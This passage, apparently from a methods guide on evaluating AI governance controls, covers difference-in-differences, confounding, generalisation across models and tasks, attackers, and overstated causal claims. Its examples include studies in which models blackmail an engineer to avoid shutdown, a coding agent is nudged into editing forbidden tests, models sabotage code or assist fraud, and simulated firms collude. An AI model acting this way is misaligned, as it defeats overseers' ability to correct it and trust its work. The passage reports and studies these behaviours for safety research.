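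Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group that doesn't get the control. Suppose violations fall from 12% to 6% in a department that installs it and from 11% to 9% in one that doesn't:

estimated effect = (12 − 6) − (11 − 9) = 4 percentage points

With 200 independent tasks in each department and period, the 95% interval runs from −4 to 12 points. This interval is too narrow if each department's results also fluctuate independently over time, and two departments are too few to measure that fluctuation.

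The key assumption is that the two departments would have changed by the same amount without the control. That amount can be measured in percentage points or as a proportion, and the choice can change the result. If violations in the comparison department had fallen from 2% to 1%, we could expect a fall of one point in the first department, to 11%, and attribute the other 5 points to the control. Or we could expect violations there to halve as well, to 6%, and attribute nothing to the control. Similar trends over a long period before the change make the assumption more believable but can't prove it. A company installing the control in one department at a time can avoid much of the problem by choosing the order at random.

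Researchers can also adjust for known differences statistically. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) follows AI agents over their working lives, much as epidemiologists follow patients, to find which behaviours precede bad outcomes. It adjusts for the underlying model and the task, and counts a behaviour only if it happened before the outcome. This helps with measured confounders, but the paper notes that others may remain.

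### Whether the effect carries over

A control can work in a well-designed trial and fail elsewhere. Results often differ between models. Afrasyab's prompt reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 43 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.8 and by 6 points with Grok 4.3, which gave few unsafe answers to begin with. Results can also differ between types of task. The blocking guardrail that Zhao and colleagues tested raised GPT-5.6 Terra's safety score from 72.5 to 78.3 on office tasks, but the model's failure rate on simulated household tasks rose from 6% to 13%.

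Evidence from a second system helps only if it concerns the effect of the control. Deng presents the SWE-agent data as a check that the findings hold in another system. In those data, the longest stretch of exploration averaged 11.0 steps in failed runs and 4.8 in successful ones. In DunCrew, however, runs with three exploration steps in a row succeeded 94.4% of the time, slightly above the overall rate of 92.5%. Governor also never ran on SWE-agent, so the data can't show that warning an agent about exploration would help it there.

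People may also try to defeat a control. AgentBound excludes prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads) and jailbreaks from its scope, so a company could learn little about such attacks from success on its benchmark. Attackers can also choose when to act, so an average over random moments would understate what they could achieve. Sawarni and colleagues sent a coding agent messages that encouraged it to edit tests it was forbidden to edit. When the agent's code already passed at least 80% of the tests, a message raised the rate of violations by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 when the code passed fewer than half.

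The most direct evidence that a gain on one test may not carry over comes from training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such tests. Training it first on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered the rate to 15%. Examples with more explicit ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and using more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

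Yet this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This second kind of training produced the same improvement on the original tests with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audit. The two kinds of training would have looked equally good on the original tests alone.

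An ablation suggests that a rewriting step made the advice data work. Claude drafted answers and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour on the original tests rose from about 1% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A team that tunes a governance control on its own benchmark faces the same risk. The team should keep a second test of a different kind that it never uses for tuning. Both tests can still miss new problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

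### How claims grow stronger in retelling

Papers often make stronger causal claims in their summaries than in their results. Deng accurately writes in a table caption that Governor "is associated with" a higher success rate, but writes in the abstract that Governor "achieves" the increase. Yu, Carroll and Bentley likewise describe tool access as "associated with" more violations in their findings and as a "causal risk amplifier" in their conclusion. They also write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools, but in their results, Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the policy in 18% of cases in two of the five categories.

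*Institutional AI* concludes in its abstract only that work on aligning groups of AI agents "may benefit" from treating the problem as one of designing institutions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether sanctions reduced collusion between two simulated firms, and some severe collusion remained. They used the same models in every regime and never compared better-aligned models with worse ones, so their results do not show that governance works where alignment fails.
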